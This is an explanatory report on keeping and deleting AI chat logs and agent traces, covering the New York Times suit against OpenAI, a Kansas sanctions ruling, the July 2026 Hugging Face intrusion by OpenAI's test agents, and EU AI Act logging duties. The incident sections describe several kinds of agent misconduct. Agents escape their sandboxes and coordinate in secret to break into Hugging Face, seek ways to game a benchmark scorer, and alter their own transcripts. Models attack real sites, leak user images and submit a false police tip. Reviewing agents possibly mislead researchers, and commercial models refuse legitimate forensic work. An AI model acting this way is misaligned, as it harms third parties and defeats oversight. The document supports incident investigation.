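OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. It also no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. But OpenAI said in October that it was still storing limited data from April to September 2025 because the Times continued to demand it. The data starts before the order, presumably because chats that users deleted in April were still within OpenAI's 30-day deletion period when the order came in mid-May. In October, a user who had deleted a chat in May and expected it to be gone by the end of June still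 could not be sure that it was.

### The dispute over 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. According to OpenAI, they first asked for 1.4 billion. The Decoder later reported that they had asked for 120 million and OpenAI had offered 20 million. The final number was 20 million consumer chats, which OpenAI selected at random from those dated December 2022 to November 2024.

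OpenAI and the publishers then disagreed about whether the publishers should get the whole sample. OpenAI had offered to search it for text from Times articles and hand over only the matches, along with general data on how people used ChatGPT. The publishers refused because they wanted to see how ChatGPT produced the outputs they complained of, and whether the problem had changed over the period.

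OpenAI objected on grounds of relevance, burden and privacy. OpenAI (2025) told Stein that, by the publishers' own admission, more than 99.99% of the 20 million chats had nothing to do with their claims about outputs, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant to those claims. In an earlier letter, OpenAI (2025) had called removing personal details from the chats "technically complicated" and warned that handing them over before it finished would increase the privacy risk. The Decoder reported that a single chat often exceeded 5,000 words and might include an address or a password. OpenAI (2025) later called the scale of the disclosure "irreconcilable" with the rule that the exchange of evidence must be proportionate to the case.

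In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the full sample with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that OpenAI had failed to explain how its users' privacy was at risk given the protective order, which restricted who could see the evidence and what they could do with it. Only the publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants would have access. On December 2, Wang refused to reconsider, and Stein affirmed the ruling on January 5, 2026.

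*Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) explains that Wang applied the same principles as for any other evidence. She found the chats relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case, and thought anonymization and the protective order reduced the privacy concerns enough. Susskind contrasts this with an earlier ruling in which Wang excused the Times from producing records of its own staff's use of AI. The Times had said it would need to review more than 80,000 entries, and Wang estimated that checking them for legally privileged material alone would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. She also found those records irrelevant to the main issue. OpenAI's sample was 250 times as large, but it was directly relevant to what ChatGPT had produced.

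OpenAI's later use of the sample suggests that Wang was right about relevance. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI's October 2026 brief relies on an expert who found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. The publishers could test that rate only if they also had the millions of chats without verbatim reproductions, because a file of search results would have shown that copying occurred but not how rarely.

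### The motion for sanctions

In July 2026 the dispute returned to deleted evidence when the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed a motion accusing OpenAI of misrepresenting what it could search and what it already had. They also asked for their legal fees, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

*OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the publishers' allegations about two other collections of chats. The publishers say the second round of questioning of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI privacy engineer, revealed that OpenAI had de-identified samples of about 10 million and 78 million chats before the lawsuit began. They say OpenAI had already searched these samples for copied text while building a system to block it, yet told the court for nearly two years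 that such searches were difficult, expensive and risky for users.

The publishers also say OpenAI left the sample they received almost useless by making about 19 billion automatic redactions, an average of 950 per chat. According to MediaPost, they told the judge that OpenAI had replaced millions of the selected chats with others, apparently because it had deleted the originals, and had blacked out links to the publishers' articles. They also alleged that OpenAI had destroyed virtually all of its API logs.

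The Daily Herald reported that the publishers want jurors to know that OpenAI deleted billions of responses despite the orders to preserve them. OpenAI has indicated it cannot restore the deleted data. It denies hiding evidence and calls the motion another attempt to get at private conversations irrelevant to the case. No decision on the motion appears to have been published by early December 2026. At that time, Stein was still considering requests from both sides to decide the main copyright questions without a trial.

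If the publishers prove that OpenAI broke the May 2025 order, they will be in a stronger position than most people who complain about lost records. A judge can punish a company for disobeying an order as well as for losing the records, as Davila did with AllRide.

### The privacy case against keeping everything

OpenAI's privacy argument doesn't depend on its motives, although it had an obvious interest in withholding evidence against itself. People had deleted chats relying on OpenAI's promise to erase them within 30 days. The court overrode that promise without hearing from most of them, and they could not take back what they had already typed. Wang was interested in these chats because people had chosen to delete them, but such chats are also likely to be among their most sensitive, which made keeping them more harmful.

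Chats also describe people who never used ChatGPT. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports on a teenager, known in court records as R.K.C., who sued four social media companies over addiction and his mental health. Defense lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a chat in which he asked what his father had meant by asking what would make him happy if a million-dollar settlement didn't.

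R.K.C.'s lawyer said the chats did not affect the outcome, but the case shows that a record kept for one purpose can be used as evidence for another. TechSpot cites a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, and notes that the real number is probably higher. Such chats generally lack the legal protection given to conversations with a lawyer or therapist. OpenAI gave authorities data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is a tiny share of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week, but a larger archive gives litigants and police more to request. OpenAI said it could use the preserved chats only to meet "legal obligations", but a valid subpoena in another case would create such an obligation.

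Some of this evidence can help protect people. In Florida, OpenAI alerted the FBI after a user repeatedly described plans to harm his ex-girlfriend. Police found that he had sent her anonymous messages, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026. OpenAI noticed the threats itself, so the case supports reading dangerous chats promptly rather than storing harmless ones for years.

A large store of private conversations is also worth stealing. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, described the company as one of the most targeted organizations in the world, facing both criminals and state intelligence services. Each extra copy of the chats gives attackers another target, and a law firm's consultants may not protect theirs as well as OpenAI protects the original. Stuckey also said OpenAI planned to encrypt messages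 so that even the company could not read them. A court could still order OpenAI to keep those chats, but might not be able to read them.

De-identification software can remove a name or a phone number, but a chat that mentions a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job may still identify its author. In September 2026, Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) reported that people working to improve OpenAI's models were reading real prompts, some with sensitive personal information. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that such details could remain visible after anonymization. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) adds that summaries of what ChatGPT remembers about a user can give reviewers more context even without a username. Removing more text may make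 chats less useful as evidence, if the publishers are right that 19 billion redactions ruined their sample.

The Times rejected the privacy objection, telling Fox News in *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy* that OpenAI's public statement "purposely misleads its users". Others doubted OpenAI's commitment to privacy. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said that if companies like OpenAI "really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data". That is a fair criticism of OpenAI for keeping tens of billions of chats, but it doesn't resolve the privacy concerns of users who had asked the company to delete theirs.

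On balance, the privacy objection to the order to keep all deleted chats is much stronger than the objection to handing over 20 million chats. The 20 million were a limited, de-identified sample that few people could see, and both sides used it. The deleted chats came from a far larger group of users, who bore the privacy risk even though their chats might never reach the court. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had not given the deleted chats to anyone.

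### A court order that required deletion

A Kansas court, by contrast, required parties to be able to delete confidential material from AI tools. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes the case, a trademark suit that Airbnb brought against Alan Tillman, who represented himself. The court's March 2026 protective order required a party to certify in writing, before giving the other side's confidential material to an AI tool, that it could delete the material from the tool at the end of the case, that no unauthorized person could see it, and that the tool was secure.

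Tillman gave no such certificate. He kept Airbnb's files in a folder on his own computer and let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use the folder for work on the case. He told Airbnb's lawyers, "Nothing has been uploaded," but conceded that Codex had reviewed a confidential expert report.

On December 2, 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the agent access to the files counted as submitting them. She had said at a hearing that she could not read the English language any other way. She permanently barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, told him to move it where his AI tools could not access it, and awarded Airbnb its expenses for briefing the sanctions motion. But she refused to ban him from using AI elsewhere in the case or to strike the filings he had written with its help. Either side may still file objections with the district judge.

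Tillman said he could erase the case folder and the outputs on his machine, but that he "cannot independently certify" what happened in the provider's retention and backup systems. Most customers couldn't certify that either. Even after the original file is deleted, passages from it may survive in the agent's transcript and the provider's logs.

The New York order could have made such a certificate false. Tillman said his ChatGPT account had been at the Business level or higher throughout the federal case. In 2025, the order covered the Business plan, formerly called Team. If he had certified that summer that he could delete everything, OpenAI would probably still have had to keep its copy.

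The clause concerned deletion at the end of the case, so Wieland's ruling does not mean that parties should delete traces while a case is under way. A trace that bears on the dispute may need to be kept until the case ends. The clause required Tillman to control the copies. A zero data retention arrangement, with the only trace on a machine he managed, would have made the promise easier to keep.

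### How agent traces differ from chats

Courts are likely to treat agent traces much as Wang treated chats, because traces are also stored electronic information. Susskind advises lawyers to name AI data in their legal holds and find out where clients keep it. The privacy objections also apply, and some are stronger. A person decides what to type into ChatGPT, but an agent told to find one invoice may open hundreds of emails from people who don't know the agent exists.

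Agent traces differ from chats in what users were promised. Much of the anger at the New York order came from individuals who had deleted their own chats. When a company runs an agent to pay suppliers, the company is the customer and has usually chosen the retention window. Its employees and suppliers still have a claim to privacy, but they have seldom deleted records themselves and relied on the deletion.

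Random sampling made the chat dispute manageable, but it doesn't work for most incidents. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT copied articles, and they could find that out from 20 million chats without anyone keeping the billions of others. If an agent sends a customer's records to a stranger, the customer needs the trace of that specific run, and a company that kept one run in every thousand would almost certainly have deleted it.

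De-identification also harms an incident investigation more than a copyright case. A count of copied articles doesn't depend on who asked for them, but investigators of a harmful agent run need to know whose account gave the instruction and who received the message. Replacing each name with a consistent code would preserve these connections if someone kept the key separately and could use it after an incident.

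Traces can be easier to sort than chats. A chat is mostly free text, so software has to search all of it for personal details, while many traces already separate the tool calls from the documents the agent read. A deployer can also label each run by customer and task. If a court ordered it to preserve one customer's records, it could keep those runs and continue deleting everyone else's.

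## How the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion was reconstructed

A year after the copyright suit forced OpenAI to keep records that its opponents wanted, OpenAI needed records for its own use. In July 2026, AI agents that it was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI still had the agents' traces and let outside researchers read many of them. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack, so it is possible to compare what each company could work out, and to calculate how much evidence a shorter retention window would have deleted.

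### How two companies linked their investigations

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a test program through one specified flaw. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated computer environments) without direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that many of the sandboxes shared. On July 8 agents found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. They collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, and ran commands on its production servers between July 11 and 13. They also copied some private data and four private code repositories.

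Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym but still saw no connection to Hugging Face.

OpenAI's responders found the connection on July 20, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had been storing in a stranger's account on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and that the same account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory had come up in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on July 21, eight days after the intrusion ended.

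The agents' traces recorded the attack as it happened, but nobody was reading them. Storing traces speeds up detection only if a person or program reads them. OpenAI has since expanded its use of software that monitors agents' reasoning text as they work, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI is judging its own fix in hindsight, but the estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly.

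### What Hugging Face could establish alone

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what the company had learned by July 16 without help from OpenAI. The attacker had got in through a malicious dataset that made one of the company's servers run the attacker's code, then collected credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. It had concluded that an autonomous AI system carried out the whole attack, using many short-lived sandboxes.

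Most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and no person had told them to attack anyone. Hugging Face did not know which model was involved and wrongly suggested that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an openly available model without restrictions.

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on July 27. It counted about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, according to the summary quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Much of the evidence came from outside the company. The agents had launched the attack from a computing environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. While Hugging Face was shutting the intrusion down, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from that environment and matched them with its own server logs. The reconstruction would probably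 have been much less detailed if Hugging Face had only locked the agents out, or had reached the environment after somebody reset it.

The list of actions gives some evidence of the agents' purpose, even without reasoning text. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, noticed that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it chose an option that only simulates the command. This suggests that the agents were not trying to cause damage, but it doesn't explain what they were trying to do.

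Hugging Face needed AI to read so many records. It first tried commercial models, which refused much of the work because real attack commands look the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits them. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An organization that stores traces for emergencies should check in advance that it has a tool that can analyze them.

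### What only the traces could show

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and full reasoning text. They also had a copy of a message board that agents had improvised inside Artifactory, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

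An ordinary deployer would seldom have this much reasoning text, but OpenAI had built these models and could store all of it.

#### Coordination

In the quoted summary, Hugging Face refers to "the agent", as if one attacker had carried out the whole intrusion. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. On July 11, an agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data, and another posted a working copy of the method. Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects and joined in. Because the agents worked through a shared base, their activity could look much like a single agent's on Hugging Face's servers.

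Agents wrote on the message board in short strings of abbreviations, and most entries were fragments of files, so the researchers had to trace messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. An investigator with only the messages would have known that agents were cooperating, but often not what a message meant or what it led another agent to do.

#### Motive

The traces also complicated the obvious explanation that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. In each ExploitGym task, an agent has to provide a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.

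The agents' reasoning text shows why they did not submit the flags they had calculated. They had read a paper about the benchmark and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents went to Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how this scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the calculated flags would have been accepted.

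Hugging Face had inferred that the agent was trying to steal solutions, and OpenAI gives much the same explanation even though it has the traces. Wijk and colleagues' account fits the order of events better, because the agents could already calculate flags two days before the break-in. But the hundreds of agents may have had different motives. The agent that prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials was seeking a restricted dataset of test runs, which might have contained both solutions and clues about scoring. Another hoped that Hugging Face's servers were connected to the test programs.

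The answer affects how a developer should respond. Removing the impossible tasks might have stopped the agents, because those tasks led them to look for ways to cheat, but locking solutions away would not have stopped agents that could already calculate them. Nobody could have learned this from Hugging Face's server logs.

#### Earlier warning signs

OpenAI's records also showed that the problem had started months before the break-in. Agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on April 20. On May 8 an agent that could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, and failed. On May 12 another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and began writing their own. By May 26 agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, and on June 26 they gained administrator access to it.

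Hugging Face could not have reconstructed this itself. Some of the May requests did reach its website under real users' tokens, but OpenAI has no evidence connecting those requests to the July break-in.

The earlier months still matter because OpenAI trained the research model while agents had access to the improvised message board and the internet. When OpenAI later searched old reasoning text, it found that the model had probed its surroundings more as training went on. In some cases, training had rewarded it for doing so. A record that began in July would have shown agents setting up a message board within a day or so, but not where the behavior came from.

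Some of the most important evidence concerned people's decisions. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders linked it to ExploitGym and the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After agents overloaded Artifactory on July 4, staff discovered that it was compromised and made repairs. OpenAI's incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board, and testing resumed on July 7. An agent's transcript would contain none of these decisions. This case is a good argument for keeping the records of human decisions that Blanche asks about in the memorandum.

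### Counting back from July 20

OpenAI evidently kept enough records for this investigation. Suppose instead that it had automatically deleted every record after a fixed period, and that staff stopped the deletion on July 20, when they found the connection to Hugging Face. This hypothetical does not describe OpenAI's actual retention policy.

| Retention window | Oldest surviving records | What investigators would still have | What they would have lost |
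|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | July 19 | The agents' activity in OpenAI's own network on July 19 | The whole intrusion |
| 15 days | July 5 | The intrusion and the message board used to organize it | The June 26 compromise of Artifactory |
| 30 days | June 20 | The June 26 compromise as well | The events of May 8 to 26, and further steps on June 4, 12 and 17 |
| Six months | January 20 | Everything, including the first file of April 20 | Nothing that OpenAI has identified |

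If OpenAI had deleted its agents' traces after 24 hours, as Google did with its chats, it might still have discovered its involvement. The files in the stranger's account and Hugging Face's records were outside OpenAI's deletion schedule. But OpenAI would have had to explain a break-in by its own agents without any record of their reasoning.

Datadog's 15-day default would have preserved the attack itself, but would have lost all of it if OpenAI had made the connection nine days later, on July 29. With a 30-day window, the trouble would have appeared to begin in late June. Datadog's longest paid setting for production traces, 90 days, would have reached back to April 21 and missed only the first file, from the day before.

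Which records survive also depends on when someone suspends deletion. An internal team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around May 26. If the team had suspended deletion that day, even a 15-day retention window would have preserved the May 12 note. An organization with a short window can therefore partly compensate by saving records after an early, unexplained alert.

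Responders often have to wipe or rebuild a compromised machine quickly, which can destroy evidence that no automatic schedule would have deleted. On July 5, OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory offline and preserved its storage. Wijk and colleagues write that the replacement started empty the next day, which erased the agents' earlier messages from the live system. The preserved storage is presumably one reason OpenAI could still date events from the spring. On July 20, OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. The copy of the message board that the outside researchers studied dates from that day.

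Six months of such traces would be expensive to store. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and one transcript could be millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Whoever chooses a retention window has to weigh that cost and the privacy of anyone whose data the agents read.

### What the outside researchers could not check

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to June 26 through July 13. Nearly all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read were from July 7 or later, and only one was from before Artifactory was replaced. The accounts of events in May and on July 19 therefore come from OpenAI alone. The researchers had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes.

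OpenAI also chose the first batch of evidence, about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers objected that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test how complete the larger set was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other investigators could use this method whenever a company hands over traces and there is a second record to compare them with.

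Most of the transcripts had small gaps. Some were left when a container, the isolated environment in which an agent worked, reset and erased the agent's recent activity. Other transcripts ended early. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The researchers suspected that something outside the agents had shut them down but could not find out what.

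The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, only an approximate start and end for each run. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct the missing timestamps. The researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates are good enough to describe how an attack grew over several days, but they could be a serious weakness in a dispute about which of two agents sent a command first. Recording an exact timestamp for each action would take almost no storage.

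Three people could not read over a thousand transcripts of this length in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided. One of these agents missed a large amount of data in a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers worried that it judged the agents it was reviewing too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

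Agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although every alteration that the researchers found was small and easy to spot.

OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published findings, and it limited direct quotations of reasoning text to 30. The researchers said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment beyond the free computing. They acknowledged that wanting other companies to invite similar investigations had influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

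Despite these limits, the findings about the number of agents and the scale of their cooperation are fairly secure, because the transcripts and the message board support each other. The findings about motive are weaker because they depend more on interpretation and on examples that unreliable AI agents selected. On August 26, the day both reports came out, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

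### Searching old traces for other incidents

The Hugging Face investigation began with an alarm. Developers also searched stored traces for incidents that had set off no alarm at all.

Anthropic reported its first results on July 30, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Its review of more than 141,000 records found that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A later search of 481 million transcripts identified four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's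 website in four separate runs.

Anthropic used a stored transcript to test whether the models would have stopped if they had known that their targets were real. Its researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation, then let it continue. The model still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Investigators who have a surviving trace can change one detail and see whether the behavior changes. Anthropic also published the transcript so that others could study it.

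OpenAI began publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the first batch covered six incidents. About a week later, the company disclosed dozens of incidents involving third parties, as Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* that OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside sites.

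*OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in some of the other incidents, agents read US Census data using publicly available keys and reposted data from the SEC. OpenAI paused training and said that its review would take months. It cannot carry out a review that long under a 30-day deletion window unless it first suspends deletion. Keeping the traces longer puts users' privacy at risk, since traces of the runs that leaked users' images may well contain those images.

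In one of Anthropic's incidents, an agent's mistake went unreported for almost three months. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable and said such cases involve grieving families.

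That was 81 days after the tip. Under a 30-day window, Anthropic would have deleted the trace on August 17. The police would still have had whatever the model typed into their form, but they might never have learned that an AI model had sent it or that the model was carrying out a practice task. Nothing crashed, and no security tool had an obvious reason to raise an alert. Traces of small incidents like this one may need to be kept longer than traces of dramatic ones, because people take longer to notice small incidents.

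### Investigating without the traces

Outside researchers uncovered some of OpenAI's incidents before the company explained them. They had to rely on what the agents left on other people's websites, which made it much harder to tell whose agents they were.

The largest case involved DSEWiki, a German wiki. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes how agents on timed research tasks began writing to it in May, although their environment was supposed to give them read-only access to the internet. They used the wiki to exchange answers and share ways around restrictions. Researchers identified about 17,000 suspected agent edits. Some accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the suspected edits came from addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The researchers also found related traffic from software that ChatGPT uses to fetch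 webpages.

Together these clues pointed to OpenAI, but none was proof. Anyone can choose an account name, and many companies rent computers from Azure. Only OpenAI's confirmation settled the matter. If the operator had been a small company that stored no traces, it might have been unable to confirm anything.

In September, Fortune (2026) reported similar discoveries. Agents had made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, leaving links to help one another with tasks. They had also traded more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, some about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed that agents had requested one news page tens of thousands of times. In doing so, they had written their search queries and one user's access key into a public log.

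Researchers could study this activity months later because the websites had kept records of what the agents wrote and roughly when. The records did not include the agents' instructions or reasoning, so an outsider could often only guess why an agent had visited a site or which model it ran on.

A year before the Hugging Face break-in, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommended that developers and deployers retain certain information and give it to incident investigators on request. It argued that investigators need to know how an agent used its tools, and that reasoning text can help them identify the cause of an incident. The Hugging Face case supports both points. But OpenAI decided whom to invite, which dates they could examine and what they could publish, so retaining traces does not guarantee that anyone outside the company can examine them.

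METR's catalogue of earlier cases, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, also shows how much outsiders depend on developers for information. By June 2026 it listed 44 incidents in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests, companies shared two anonymously, and the other 24 came from public documents. Anthropic had published 21 of those 24, and OpenAI three. No agent in these 44 incidents had effectively erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. It also warned that there might be much more severe incidents that companies had not reported or had never noticed.

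## European rules that require both keeping and deleting logs

OpenAI and Anthropic could search months of old traces because they had chosen to keep them. The European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of "high-risk" AI systems for at least six months. Those logs often contain personal information, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to delete once they no longer need it.

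A company can usually comply with both laws if it decides in advance what each part of a trace is for. This is harder until December 2027, because only the duty to delete applies before then.

### From automatic logs to incident reports

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the full text, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, these logs should help people spot situations in which a system becomes risky or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

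The Act specifies what the log must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for a face in a police database. That log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result. The Act has no such list for agents, so a company that sells a hiring agent has to decide for itself whether it must log the agent's instructions, tool calls and reasoning text.

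Article 19, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, then requires the provider to keep these logs. Article 26(6), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the same of the deployer. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, so a longer period may apply to them, as it does to US brokers' messages.

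Companies must keep only the logs under their control, and several companies may hold parts of one trace. If a hiring agent runs on its vendor's servers, the employer may have no logs to keep, and the duty falls mainly on the vendor. The company that supplies the underlying language model is usually a third party and may still delete prompts after 30 days, so the vendor would have to save its own copy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the vendor and the model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs.

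An employer that controls its logs but stores them only with a monitoring vendor would have to change a default retention period like Datadog's 15 days. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that mid-sized companies tend to have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

Article 73 covers what happens after a serious incident. According to the definition in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, this is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

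- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A hiring agent that rejected people because of their ethnicity would come under the third item.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report the incident as soon as it finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a critical infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement. A deployer that discovers the incident must immediately tell the provider, then the authorities. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance makes the deployer responsible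 for reporting if the provider does not answer within 24 hours.

All these deadlines start on the day someone becomes aware of the incident. If an employer discovers discrimination in the eighth month, it can report on time and still have no logs to examine.

The provider must also investigate without delay. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Unlike a US legal hold, Article 73 does not expressly require the provider to suspend automatic deletion, so it protects the system more clearly than its logs. A careful provider would suspend deletion anyway, since it could hardly investigate without the logs.

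The 2026 amendments partly fill this gap. The AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission, can now order companies under its supervision to retain the data it needs to assess their compliance. It mainly supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, while the minimum retention period for logs is six months.

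### When the duties start, and which agents they miss

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out the new dates. The high-risk category covers listed uses, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice. It also covers AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one.

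| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR | May 25, 2018 |
| Incident duties for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Article 73, on paper | August 2, 2026 |
| Articles 12, 19 and 26 for listed uses, such as recruitment | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 12, 19 and 26 for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

Article 73 has its own application date, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* notes, but it has no practical effect yet. Commission slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) explain that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so the Act's other duties for high-risk systems apply to nobody before then. The slides described the Commission's proposal, but the final law postponed the same classification rules.

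Even after December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will not cover hiring agents first sold before that date unless their design changes significantly. Agents intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. Vendors update agents often, and the amending law does not settle whether replacing the underlying language model is a significant change.

Many other agents, such as those that send invoices, write code or manage someone's calendar, are normally not high-risk. The Commission's slides give customer-service chatbots as another example. The classification depends mostly on what people use a system for, so a simple program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a coding agent that can delete a company's database may not be.

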